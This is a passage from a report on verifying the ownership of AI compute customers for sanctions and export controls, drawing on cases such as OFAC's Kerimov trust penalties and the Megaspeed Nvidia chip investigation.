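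| Cayman Islands | 25% or more | Mainly the company's service provider | Directors' names; owners on application |

All eight also count some forms of control without shares, so most of them should have Castell on record, even if the operator can't see the entry.

### How accurate the entries are

Most of the evidence comes from the UK, because outsiders can download its register of people with significant control (PSC) and test it. Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, analysed the data in 2018, when the register held about four million companies. It found 345 companies with a beneficial owner who was a disqualified director, and 7,848 that shared an owner, officer or postcode with a company suspected of money laundering. More than 208,000 were registered at "company factories", addresses shared by large numbers of companies. The group cautioned that none of these signs proves wrongdoing.

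The same project found entries that could not be right, including about 4,000 owners under two years old and several hundred companies that appeared to own themselves through circular chains. More than 300,000 companies declared no beneficial owner. Some of those declarations were probably correct, since a company like Garnet, with five equal founders, may have nobody above 25 percent. An operator can't tell from the register whether a company has no large owner or failed to name one.

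Britain's separate register of foreign companies that own land did worse on one measure. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani and colleagues, 2023) examined 152,000 properties in England and Wales held through overseas companies and found that information on the beneficial owner was missing or hidden from the public for about 70 percent of them. Trusts accounted for much of this, because the law at the time kept their details private. The companies whose owners the public couldn't identify had often filed what the law required.

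Identity verification has removed some of the worst entries. ABC Money reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate PSC addresses. The personal data corrections equal about 0.6 percent of the 12.18 million verified appointments. This is not the register's error rate, because verification checks for wrong names, birth dates and addresses, not for false claims of ownership.

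FATF's evaluations cover far more countries, but they judge each system as a whole instead of sampling entries. Its 2022 report on compliance found that 52 percent of the countries assessed had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 percent were applying them effectively. FATF rated China non-compliant with Recommendation 24 in 2019. It raised the United States from non-compliant to largely compliant in 2024 because of the Corporate Transparency Act, but FinCEN exempted American companies from the Act a year later. The UK received a good rating for effectiveness in 2018, the same year Global Witness found toddlers listed as owners in its register, so an operator can't judge a single entry by the country's rating.

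### Open and closed registries

The case for closing registries to the public is strongest for owners who have done nothing wrong. An open registry lets anyone work out what a person owns, keep the information and pass it on. One owner in the Luxembourg cases argued that publication exposed him and his family to fraud, kidnapping and extortion. The Court of Justice was concerned that owners could hardly defend themselves against abuse once strangers had copied the data.

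Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act* explains that the US appeals court called the Act "a uniform and limited reporting requirement" and found that it does not, on its face, violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The Act sends owners' information to a confidential government database, so the court was not deciding whether that information could be made public. Both rulings are consistent with the view that a state may collect owners' names but needs a better reason to publish them.

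Supporters of open registries point to their use in ordinary business. Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) puts the value of its data to users at £1 billion to £3 billion a year, and presents disclosure as something companies owe in return for limited liability. Open registries also let outsiders find mistakes. Global Witness could count the toddlers listed as owners in the British data. Nobody outside government can run the same test in Singapore or Hong Kong, so the lack of similar scandals there is poor evidence that their entries are more accurate.

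Giving counterparties access to ownership registers is a reasonable compromise for checking compute customers. The operator could see who owns a company it is about to sign with, without the owners' names being published on the open internet. But it could not search by person, as it can on the British register, where it can look up a Birch sister and find that she also owns three of its other customers. That may matter more than her stake in Alder. Counterparty access would also be more useful if the law explicitly allowed it for export control and sanctions checks as well as anti-money-laundering checks.

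### Identifiers and commercial databases

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which the Financial Stability Board set up in 2014, publishes LEI records for free. Each record gives the company's legal and headquarters addresses, and should name its direct and ultimate parents. This is close to the information needed to apply the remote access rule, so an LEI is a quick first check on where a customer's group is based. The record also shows whether the firm that issued the code checked the details against another source or relied only on what the company reported.

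The "parent" in an LEI record is the company that includes the customer in its consolidated accounts. A joint venture that two companies own equally often has no such parent, so its record may show none even if both owners are on the Entity List. LEI records also don't name individuals, so Alder's would show only that natural persons control it. A company may also withhold its parent's name for legal or confidentiality reasons. Only around three million LEIs exist, mostly for companies that trade in financial markets, so a newly formed company that rents chips may well have none.

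Commercial databases such as Moody's Orbis and Dun & Bradstreet combine registry filings, company accounts and news from many countries into one chart. They save an operator days of work on a group with subsidiaries in ten countries, and they can keep old entries that a registry no longer displays. But their coverage is uneven. *Coverage and Representativeness of Orbis Data* (Bajgar et al., 2020) found that companies in Orbis tend to be larger and older than companies in general. This is a drawback for compute checks because the customer that most needs checking may be small and six months old.

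A database also can't confirm a registry entry that it copied. If Alder files a false owner with Companies House and a vendor imports the entry, the operator will see the same name in two places and may think it has two sources. The operator should ask the vendor where and when it got each link in the chart.

### Comparing the declaration with the records

Besides the customer's signed declaration and the registry records, the operator needs a third source that doesn't derive from either. A parent's audited accounts usually list its main subsidiaries, and stock exchange filings name large shareholders. The UK also publishes charges, which are lenders' claims on a company's assets. If Alder were British and Castell's loan to it were secured, the loan would appear among those charges even if Alder had left Castell off both its declaration and the PSC register.

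The operator should save a dated copy of each record before asking the customer about mismatches, because companies can amend their entries. It can then sort the mismatches by probable cause.

| What the operator finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The registry still shows a previous owner | A recent sale | Get the transfer document, and screen both buyer and seller |
| A declared owner is missing from the registry | A different threshold or way of counting indirect stakes | Recalculate from the chart under the registry's own rules |
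| Names match but birth dates or nationalities don't | A typing error, or two people | Compare identity documents and screen both versions |
| The registry lists an owner whom the customer left out | Carelessness or concealment | Give no access to chips until the customer explains and the operator has screened the name |
| A third source shows a lender or parent that appears nowhere else | Control that the form didn't ask about, or concealment | Read the loan or shareholders' agreement |
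| There is no record to compare | A closed registry or an exempt company | Ask for certified copies, and mark the owner as unverified |

The difference over Betty is harmless, since a bank-style form would include her and a UK entry could correctly omit her. An operator that treated every discrepancy as suspicious would have to investigate cases like hers, leaving less time to find owners whom customers actually hid. The last row also needs care, because a file can show no mismatches when the operator had nothing to compare. This would be true of an American customer with no entry in any registry, and it doesn't count as passing a registry check.

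It is better to start with an open question, such as "Has anyone else owned shares in the past year?" This reveals less than "Why does the registry list Mr X?" and shows whether the customer will volunteer the name. If the customer says the registry is wrong, the operator can ask it to correct the entry and provide the share transfer or board minute that supports the correction. A new filing made the day after the question doesn't by itself show that the correction is true.

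The UK register records when each person with significant control gained or lost that status, and these dates can be as informative as the names. Suppose the register shows that a Shanghai investor held 60 percent of a customer until three weeks before the application, when a former employee of his took over the whole stake. Even if the declaration, the registry and the latest accounts all list her as the owner by the time the operator checks, the operator should still ask what she paid for the shares and where the money came from.

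## How nominees and front companies get through ownership checks

An operator can match a customer's declaration to every registry and still record the wrong owner, because the person on the register may hold the shares for someone else. For example, the former employee who took over the Shanghai investor's stake may be holding it for him, unless she paid a fair price with her own money.

### Stakes just below a threshold

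A customer still passes OFAC's test if a blocked person owns 49 percent of it, and a 24 percent owner isn't listed on a bank-style form. Stakes just below the thresholds are little evidence of evasion on their own, because joint-venture partners often agree on a 49/51 split to give one of them the final say, and founders fall below 25 percent as they sell shares to investors.

The operator can learn more from the history of the stake. If a blocked person has held 49 percent of the customer since it was founded and a large Japanese manufacturer holds the rest, the operator has little reason to doubt the split. The operator has more reason to doubt it if he held 60 percent until last month and then sold 11 points to his finance director. If the director is holding those shares for him, OFAC would still treat him as owning 60 percent, and the customer would be blocked.

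An owner can also hide a large stake by splitting it among several holders who each stay below the disclosure threshold. These holders may have bought in on the same day, used the same address, or borrowed the purchase money from the same lender. The operator can ask for the record of share transfers and any agreement that requires shareholders to vote together. Lowering the threshold would add the small holders' names to the file but wouldn't show whom they act for.

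### Nominee shareholders and directors

A nominee passes most checks because she is a real person with a real passport and no history of sanctions. Some nominees are professionals who sit on dozens of boards for a fee. Others are informal nominees, such as a spouse, child or business associate, and the FATF–Egmont study of concealed ownership calls them "straw men".

The FATF–Egmont Group report draws on 106 cases supplied by investigators and financial intelligence units. Nominees, particularly informal ones, appeared in a large majority of them. Shell companies were also a key feature, while front companies were less common. The authorities had already uncovered these schemes, so the cases are good evidence of how people hide ownership, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many nominees are hiding something.

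In most of the cases, the hidden owner used layers of companies and helpers but also kept some direct control of the assets. That control is the most useful clue for a checker, so an operator should look for someone who behaves like an owner without having a role that explains it. This person may negotiate the price, or the director may have to phone them before agreeing to a contract change.

Nominee shareholders often hold stakes they don't seem able to afford. Jarvis should be able to explain how an employee's salary paid for 60 percent of a company with $34 million to spend on chips, and her bank records should support the explanation. A nominee director may know almost nothing about the business, and a 20-minute call about why the company needs 4,000 chips would probably reveal that. The operator should also ask whether the company has granted anyone a general power of attorney, which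 lets another person sign on the company's behalf. The person it names may be the one giving the orders.

### Front companies that buy chips

Front companies may be less common than shell companies in money-laundering cases, but they are well suited to buying technology, because a supplier expects its customer to have staff, an office and a plausible use for the goods. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Russian Military Supply Chain, Kremlin-linked Networks, and Elites* (2022) describes two front companies that served Milandr, a Russian microelectronics company with links to military research.

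One was Milur Electronics in Armenia, set up to order from foreign factories, make microchips and sell abroad. Its main shareholder was a Swiss company, so a supplier that looked up its owner would have found a Swiss name. The other was Sharp Edge Engineering in Taiwan, which bought components from Asian companies.

The companies were linked by who ran them and who used their accounts. Mikhail Pavlyuk was general director of both Milandr and Milur Electronics. Milandr's employees tried to get into Milur's network to do business themselves, and they bought equipment through a Sharp Edge account. OFAC listed Pavlyuk on the day it exposed the network, so an earlier search of the SDN List would not have found him. A supplier that checked which other companies he managed could have found Milandr.

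### The firms that form companies

International standards require professional firms that set up companies to identify their clients, which might reassure an operator whose customer was set up by one. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms follow these standards in an experiment published in 2012, described in *Global Shell Games*. Posing as consultants who wanted to form a company and keep their identities confidential, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

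The researchers randomly varied the emails. In the baseline version, the sender came from a rich country with little corruption. Other versions hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and whether it asked for certified identity documents.

In 48 percent of their replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. If each reply independently had a 48 percent chance of coming from a lax firm, someone who received three would have about an 86 percent chance (1 − 0.52³) of finding at least one. Firms answered fewer of the emails that suggested crime, but those that answered were no more careful about documents. Mentioning the rules made little difference, and offering more money made firms less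 likely to ask for identification. Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, so a Cayman company isn't necessarily harder to trace than one from Delaware.

The researchers recorded what firms asked for by email and didn't buy the companies, so some firms might have demanded documents later. Several countries have also tightened their rules since 2012. But asking for a passport was only the minimum requirement, and a firm that got one from Jarvis would have met it without learning about the investor.

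Most of the cases that the FATF–Egmont Group collected involved professional intermediaries, and the group judged about half of those intermediaries complicit and the rest unwitting or negligent. Company service providers were the most common intermediaries and usually carried out someone else's plan, while accountants were the most likely to have designed it. Only four intermediaries in the study reported suspicious activity, all in countries that regulate their professions. A lawyer's letter confirming a customer's ownership is therefore only as reliable as the documents behind it, so the operator should ask which documents the lawyer read.

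### Control through a loan or contract

Castell can get past a bank's form and the 50 Percent Rule without a nominee, because his power over Alder comes from a loan agreement instead of shares.

The accounts may reveal this kind of control even if nobody produces the agreement. If the sisters put in $10,000 and Castell lent $40 million, the sisters own a company that would fail if Castell demanded repayment. Other signs are a loan with no interest or no repayment date, and a requirement that the lender consent to ordinary contracts.

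Lenders commonly demand some say over a borrower. A bank may forbid new debt, and a venture lender may take a right to convert its loan into shares. But such lenders can normally replace the board only after a default, if at all. Castell can replace it at any time, which puts him closer to an owner than to a creditor.

### Long chains across several countries

An operator can apply OFAC's 50 Percent Rule to an ownership chain of any length if it knows who owns each entity, but this is less likely when the chain is long. Suppose a Singapore customer belongs to a Hong Kong company, which belongs to a British Virgin Islands company, which belongs to a Cayman fund. The public registries don't show the beneficial owners of any of them, so the operator may have only the copies of ownership documents that the customer supplied for all four, and a single false document near the top would make the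 calculation worthless.

Investors often have ordinary reasons for using chains of companies, such as tax treaties or raising money from several countries. The customer should be able to explain why each company exists, and its lawyers will normally have a diagram ready. A holding company with no staff, no other investments and no connection to the country where it is registered is more worrying if nobody can explain it. It also helps to ask which company in the chain paid for the shares in the company below it, and where it got the money.

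### Trusts and transfers to relatives

Because a bank's form names a trust's trustee as the owner, the person who supplied the money may appear nowhere on it.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) gives several examples of people using trusts and relatives to get through ownership checks. One blocked oligarch transferred his private jet to a trust whose only beneficiary was his wife, and kept flying in it. Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company called Sentimare to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his four young children. On paper, Potanin no longer owned any of Sentimare. OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest in the foundations. It stopped their money from moving through American banks, and in June 2024 it added Sentimare and the foundations to the SDN List.

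When a company's owner on paper is a young child, someone else must be making the decisions. When the owner is an adult relative, the operator has to find out who decides, and the date of the transfer is a good place to start. Families do pass on businesses, but a gift made within a week of OFAC listing the giver needs a better explanation than one made ten years earlier.

If a transfer took place after the owner was listed, its date can also settle whether the property is still blocked. OFAC doesn't recognise a transfer it hasn't authorised if the property is in the United States or an American holds it. That property stays blocked even if the buyer is honest. If a blocked person abroad sells shares in a foreign company to another foreigner, the sale may be genuine, and the operator has to judge it on the facts.

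### Kerimov and the Heritage Trust

OFAC has tested the limits of the 50 percent calculation mainly in cases involving Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire and senator. It put him on the SDN List on 6 April 2018. Nine months earlier, his American assets had gone into Heritage Trust in Delaware. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *OFAC blocks Delaware-based trust to prevent access by Russian oligarch* (2022) notes that one of his nephews, Ruslan Gadzhiyev, was a beneficiary. The trust owned Definition Services, a company in the British Virgin Islands, which owned Prosperity Investments, a partnership in Guernsey.

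Bloomberg's *Citi Oversaw $1 Billion for Trust US Tied to Sanctioned Oligarch* (2025) reports that Citigroup set up the trust with money from Kerimov and administered more than $1 billion of its transactions after he was sanctioned. An operator that accepted the trust as a customer because a large bank already had would have been misled about who was behind it.

OFAC discovered the trust after it learned in April 2021 that someone was about to transfer shares in an American company, allegedly for a blocked person's benefit, and traced the shares to Heritage. It blocked the trust, which then held about $1.3 billion, in June 2022, more than four years after Kerimov was added to the SDN List.

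### Two firms with legal advice

GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, had managed some of this money since 2016. According to OFAC (2025), its senior managers visited Kerimov's estate in France at least twice that year, once travelling on his plane, and showed him an American company's prototypes. He agreed to invest $20 million through Prosperity. After that, the managers dealt with another nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on instructions from "the Investor".

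When OFAC listed Kerimov, GVA asked for a legal opinion. The opinion, which it received in May 2018, concluded that Prosperity wasn't blocked because no one on the SDN List nominally owned half of it. It also warned that Kerimov must not be involved, directly or indirectly, in any sale of the shares. GVA then moved the investment from Prosperity to Definition, consulted Gadzhiev about two attempted sales, and prepared to distribute the shares.

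In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the most the law allowed. About $2 million of that was for 28 months of incomplete answers to a subpoena. The other $214 million is twice the combined value of GVA's four dealings:

2 × ($18.5m + $20m + $50m + $18.5m) = $214m

Three of the four were attempts that failed, but OFAC counted them in full.

IPI Partners, which settled in December 2025, is closer to a compute operator because it invests in and runs data centres. Definition had committed $50 million to IPI's fund. OFAC (2025) found that a senior member of IPI's investment committee had met Gadzhiev in San Francisco and spent an afternoon with Kerimov at his estate.

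After the listing, IPI did much of what a compliance manual would recommend. It consulted sanctions lawyers and showed them the trust's documents. It screened the other names in those documents and found no matches. A representative of Definition confirmed in writing that Kerimov had no affiliation with the company or its owners, and Definition attested separately that none of its money came from a sanctioned person. The lawyers advised IPI that it didn't have to block the account, because Kerimov did not formally own half of Definition.

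IPI hadn't told the lawyers about the meetings, or that the banker who arranged the introduction was known as Kerimov's "gatekeeper". It continued to deal with Gadzhiev, whom OFAC didn't list until November 2022, so screening his name would have found nothing either. Over the next four years IPI exchanged 51 payments with Definition. IPI agreed to pay $11,485,352, 20 percent below the base penalty.

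The penalties differ largely because the firms knew different things. OFAC found that GVA's managers had actual knowledge of Kerimov's interest and ignored a specific warning, so it started from the legal maximum. It found that IPI had "reason to know" and classed its violations as non-egregious, so it started from a much lower amount.

In a third case, reported in Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, a lawyer who had been a US official paid $1,092,000 in December 2025 over work as a fiduciary of a sanctioned Russian's trust. The lawyer had also received advice that the trust did not appear to be blocked, but had worked with the Russian's network and should have known that a proxy was still making decisions on the Russian's behalf.

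### Why the percentage gave the wrong answer

US sanctions freeze any "interest in property" that a blocked person has. The 50 Percent Rule is one way to identify such an interest, but it suits companies with shares, and a trust has none. Comsure's *Guernsey-based Prosperity Investments, LP, linked to OFAC $216 million fine* explains that any interest a blocked person has in a trust blocks the whole asset. On that reading, Kerimov's interest in Heritage blocked the trust and everything it owned, including Definition and Prosperity.

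In both cases, the lawyers checked whether Kerimov was a formal owner and stopped when they found he was not. They needed to ask first whether he had kept an interest in the trust at the top of the ownership chain. That depended on who gave instructions and who benefited, which the clients' own executives knew.

### OFAC's warning signs

The March 2026 guidance extends this reasoning to any transfer that hides a blocked person's interest instead of ending it. OFAC lists seven warning signs, and most have a recognisable equivalent in a compute customer's file.

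| OFAC's warning sign | What a compute operator might find |
|---|---|
| Terms that make no commercial sense | Jarvis paid one dollar for 60 percent of a company with $34 million to spend |
| A transfer to a relative or close associate | The new owner is the old owner's wife, nephew or former employee |
| A transfer with no clear purpose, or to someone without relevant experience | The new owner of an AI company has only ever managed rental flats |
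| Needlessly complex structures in higher-risk jurisdictions | Four holding companies in three countries sit above a firm with 12 employees |
| The blocked person's continued involvement | The previous owner joins the call at which the operator agrees a price |
| A transfer close to the date of the listing | The share transfer is dated six days before OFAC listed the seller |
| Evasive answers about the blocked person | Asked who approves spending, the director replies that the seller "has no formal role" |

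OFAC doesn't treat any of these signs, or any combination of them, as conclusive. A sale to an unrelated buyer at market value, after competing offers, suggests a genuine transfer, so the operator should ask for the sale agreement, a valuation and proof of payment. If those documents are sound, the transfer may be lawful even if its date looked suspicious.

The guidance has no legal force of its own, and OFAC intends the signs for cases where information suggests that a blocked person had a "prior, documented interest" in the property. An operator doesn't have to check all seven for every customer, but it does need to look at past owners as well as current ones, because the latest shareholder list won't show a blocked person's former stake.

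### A standard without a clear line

The law firm Davis Polk argues that the guidance erodes the 50 Percent Rule. The objection has merit, because an operator could correctly calculate a customer's blocked ownership as 0 percent, then find three of the seven signs and have no way to tell whether three is enough. A cautious operator would refuse such customers, some of which would be family businesses with untidy paperwork. Jenner & Block describes the 50 percent test as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is accurate but leaves operators unsure how far beyond the test their checks should go.

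A strict percentage test has a worse flaw, which is that the blocked person can choose the ownership structure the operator checks. Kerimov's formal stake in Definition was below half throughout, but he had personally discussed investments with the people managing the money. If a lawyer's letter about percentages had been a complete defence, GVA could have consulted his nephew about every sale without breaking the law. The standard is also clearer in practice than the list of signs suggests. In all three penalty cases, someone at the firm had dealt with the blocked person or his representatives and carried on.

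That leaves firms with no such contact in an uncertain position. Suppose Definition had asked to rent chips in 2019 from an operator whose staff had never met Kerimov or Gadzhiev. If the operator had used a bank-style form, it would have recorded the trustee, screened the name and found nothing. If it had asked for the trust's papers, it would have seen, as IPI's lawyers did, that the trust's original money came from Kerimov, who was on the SDN List. Under the 2026 guidance, that would be reason enough to look for the warning signs, even without a meeting in France.

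Liability is strict, so either operator would have broken the law by serving a blocked company. None of the three cases shows how heavily OFAC would penalise a firm that made reasonable inquiries but was still deceived. OFAC's emphasis on what a firm knew suggests a much smaller penalty, or none, but an operator can't rely on that the way it could rely on a written exemption.

A standard based on knowledge can reward firms for not asking, since an operator that never requests the trust's papers can't have read Kerimov's name in them. The phrase "reason to know" limits this risk. OFAC criticised IPI for failing to inquire further when it already had grounds to doubt Definition's attestation. The incentive not to ask is strongest for an operator with no warning at all, which is a good reason to make questions about trusts and past owners standard in every large contract.

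The cases also show that a company's knowledge includes what its senior staff learn outside the compliance department. At a compute operator, sales staff are the most likely to meet a hidden owner. If an account manager flies to Moscow to discuss Alder's contract with a man who appears nowhere in Alder's papers, the compliance team needs that man's name before it asks a lawyer for an opinion. The simplest safeguard is to ask everyone who has dealt with the customer to list the people they met and whom those people appeared to represent, and to give the lawyer those lists with the ownership chart.

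## Ownership checks in the Megaspeed case and other overseas compute deals

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, had no revenue in 2023 and within two years was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As a compute operator, it ran data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and reportedly rented much of their computing power to Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, was the customer of record. Nvidia, as the supplier, had to decide whether to sell to Megaspeed.

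### Three owners in 2023

Megaspeed dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International. It came out of 7Road, a Chinese games company with state-backed investors, as Shilov reported in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In March 2023 it took its present name and passed to a company called Huang Le Limited, according to registry records in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. A Bloomberg story in Hindustan Times, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*, adds that she briefly held the business through the British Virgin Islands.

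She sold it in November 2023 to Swiftdata, a Singapore company then only weeks old, as Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) confirms from business filings. She left Megaspeed's board on 10 November, the same day Swiftdata's director, Tan Yong Pong, joined it, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. Tan is now the sole director of both companies.

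A headquarters test would have pointed to China until March 2023, when 7Road gave up Megaspeed. BIS did not adopt that test until October 2023, so on paper Megaspeed passed it from the start. A 25 percent test would have identified Alice Huang between March and November 2023 and then led to whoever owned Swiftdata. A 50 percent test would not have flagged Megaspeed in either period, because no known owner was on a US restricted list.

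Swiftdata has several features of a shell company. In April 2026 it moved its registered address to a unit in a business park. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, in The Straits Times, reports that the co-founder of the design firm there had never heard of Swiftdata. The two companies shared a company secretary, which may explain the address, and small companies often register at an address where they don't work. A checker would learn more from Swiftdata's shareholder list and from asking how the new owner paid for Megaspeed.

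UA.News' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* calls Alice Huang Megaspeed's controlling shareholder. But the registry shows Swiftdata holding all 10 million shares, so the description could be right only if Huang controlled Swiftdata, and the article gives no evidence that she did.

### Alibaba's deposit

Apex's ownership is much easier to trace. Singapore records list its immediate parent as Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding and its ultimate parent as Alibaba Group Holding, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Apex's registered address is a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease. A headquarters test would have traced Apex to Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, within an hour or so.

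Apex and Megaspeed signed a service agreement on 8 January 2024. The registry documents don't state its purpose, but a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that it was for renting AI computing power. On 18 June, Megaspeed received a prepayment of up to nearly $474 million from Apex. Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral, and Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment. According to customs records, Megaspeed's first Nvidia imports came within a week of that payment.

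Bloomberg's source described the money as a deposit and said that small cloud companies normally wait for a guaranteed user before they buy chips. This explanation is commercially plausible, but it also means that Megaspeed knew who would use the computing power before it had the hardware, and that a supplier could have asked who the user was.

Nvidia may have known the likely end user without asking, even before Megaspeed had its present name. The Information, another news outlet, reported that Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, before the US restricted chip sales to China, intending Alibaba to become her customer.

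Megaspeed's accounts would have raised the same question. It had assets of $2.98 billion at the end of 2024 and liabilities of nearly the same amount, according to the company records in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Swiftdata owned all the shares, but other people's money had paid for nearly all of Megaspeed's assets. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records puts Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware at about $4.6 billion, over a thousand times the cash it held in 2023. Megaspeed hasn't disclosed where it got the money.

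Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its claim needed independent support. Corporate records support the claim that the financing existed, but not the amount. Reuters later reported that Apex had made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies combined.

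Reuters also reviewed internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals worth $13.3 billion, which Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* summarises. One entry linked to Apex was a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100. Even if each system held only eight chips, their combined processing performance would be:

440 × 8 × 36,000 ≈ 127 million TPP

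That is more than ten times the threshold in the November 2026 remote access rule. The records show what Megaspeed approved, which may differ from what it received. They don't identify the final users or show that anyone in China logged in or that hardware went there. There is good evidence that Alibaba's subsidiary paid for computing on a very large scale, but the records don't link that computing to a particular model.

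### What investigators have established

A BIS official visited one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres in September 2024. محمد (2025), in *لغز Megaspeed*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that some Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. US officials therefore suspected that Megaspeed might send it elsewhere after the visit, but they had no conclusive evidence. Nvidia told the newspaper that its own review had found that a single company owned all of Megaspeed, and it denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. The ownership finding matches the registry, but it doesn't show whether a Chinese company such as Alibaba was using the chips.

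The Commerce and Justice departments gave their own account in a joint statement in November 2026. MeriTalk reports that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce carried out an on-site check with the Singapore authorities, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. Justice then took over the criminal investigation, which continues.

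Alice Huang attended the on-site check on 24 June 2025, nineteen months after she left the board. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has since said that she was then Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025, which also implies that she kept some role after 2023. Anyone who relied on the list of directors would have recorded only Tan.

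The ministry also said that Singapore police had investigated possible false declarations about servers that Megaspeed and other companies sent through Singapore to Malaysia (The Straits Times, *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, 2026). In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offence by Huang. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning. The ministry said it had received only limited information from the US and other jurisdictions. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people remain open.

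These findings are good evidence that she had more power over Megaspeed than its public records showed, but they don't establish that she owned it, because "controller" can describe a chief executive as well as a shareholder.

Proof that she owned Megaspeed would have changed little. She was not on any US restricted list, so neither 50 percent rule would have applied, and an individual shareholder has no headquarters. It would have given a supplier reason to ask more questions, and under the November 2026 rule her residence in Hong Kong would belong in the supplier's records. The licence would still depend mainly on who was using the computing.

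Whether chips reached China is a separate issue, because ownership tests cannot show where a chip is. Bloomberg reported a discrepancy of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's deliveries and Nvidia's reports to the US authorities, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). Bloomberg later found references to Blackwell hardware in filings about a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, but no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the hardware there, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*.

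| Date | 50 percent test | 25 percent and control tests | Headquarters test | Who is the computing for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023: Huang Le Limited owns Megaspeed | No listed owner known | Alice Huang | A British Virgin Islands parent, so the checker must ask who runs it and where | No revenue yet; reportedly intended for Alibaba |
| November 2023: Swiftdata buys it | No listed owner known | Swiftdata's shareholders, and Tan as director | Singapore | The same |
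| June 2024: Apex prepays | No listed owner known | The same | Singapore for Megaspeed, China for Apex | Apex, and through it Alibaba |
| June 2025: on-site check | No listed owner known | Alice Huang as chief executive, if Megaspeed names her | The same | Alibaba and any other large users |
| November 2026: Entity List additions | Swiftdata and Megaspeed are now listed owners | Swiftdata's shareholders, and Tan as chief executive | The same | Still needs a current answer |

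From 2024 onwards, the quickest way to identify Alibaba would have been to ask Megaspeed who was renting its computing power. Megaspeed would have been fairly likely to answer truthfully, because the US government allowed such rentals for years and neither company had much reason to lie about them. BIS now disputes that all such rentals were lawful, but few people in the industry doubted it at the time.

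### Seven names on the Entity List

On 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. A Commerce official told Reuters that all six were linked to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The six are its parent Swiftdata, three subsidiaries in Malaysia, one in Thailand, and Apex. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, Global News reports. If so, a supplier that waited for a company to be listed before refusing to sell to it would have been relying on a list whose timing depended partly on trade diplomacy.

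BIS had to name each company because the Affiliates Rule is not in force until at least January 2027. If the rule had been in force, listing Swiftdata would have restricted Megaspeed, which Swiftdata owns outright, and all of Megaspeed's foreign subsidiaries. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries, and those in Indonesia, Australia and the US appear to be missing from the list. The Indonesian company, in which Megaspeed holds 99 percent, was one of the two largest recipients of Megaspeed's shipments.

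Accounts of the list differ on this point. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* includes "PT Megaspeed International", and PT is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. But the same article places all seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Straits Times lists a Malaysian subsidiary with a similar name. A supplier with an order from Jakarta should check the entry in the Federal Register.

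Even if the Indonesian subsidiary is unlisted, it needs a licence for advanced chips, because the November rule also requires one for shipments to Indonesia and four other countries. BIS would have more freedom to approve that licence, since it reviews applications for listed companies with a presumption of denial. The Affiliates Rule would remove this difference between listed and unlisted companies for the Indonesian and Australian subsidiaries, but not for the American one, because it excludes US companies. That exclusion would also exempt Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker in Megaspeed's transaction records. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023.

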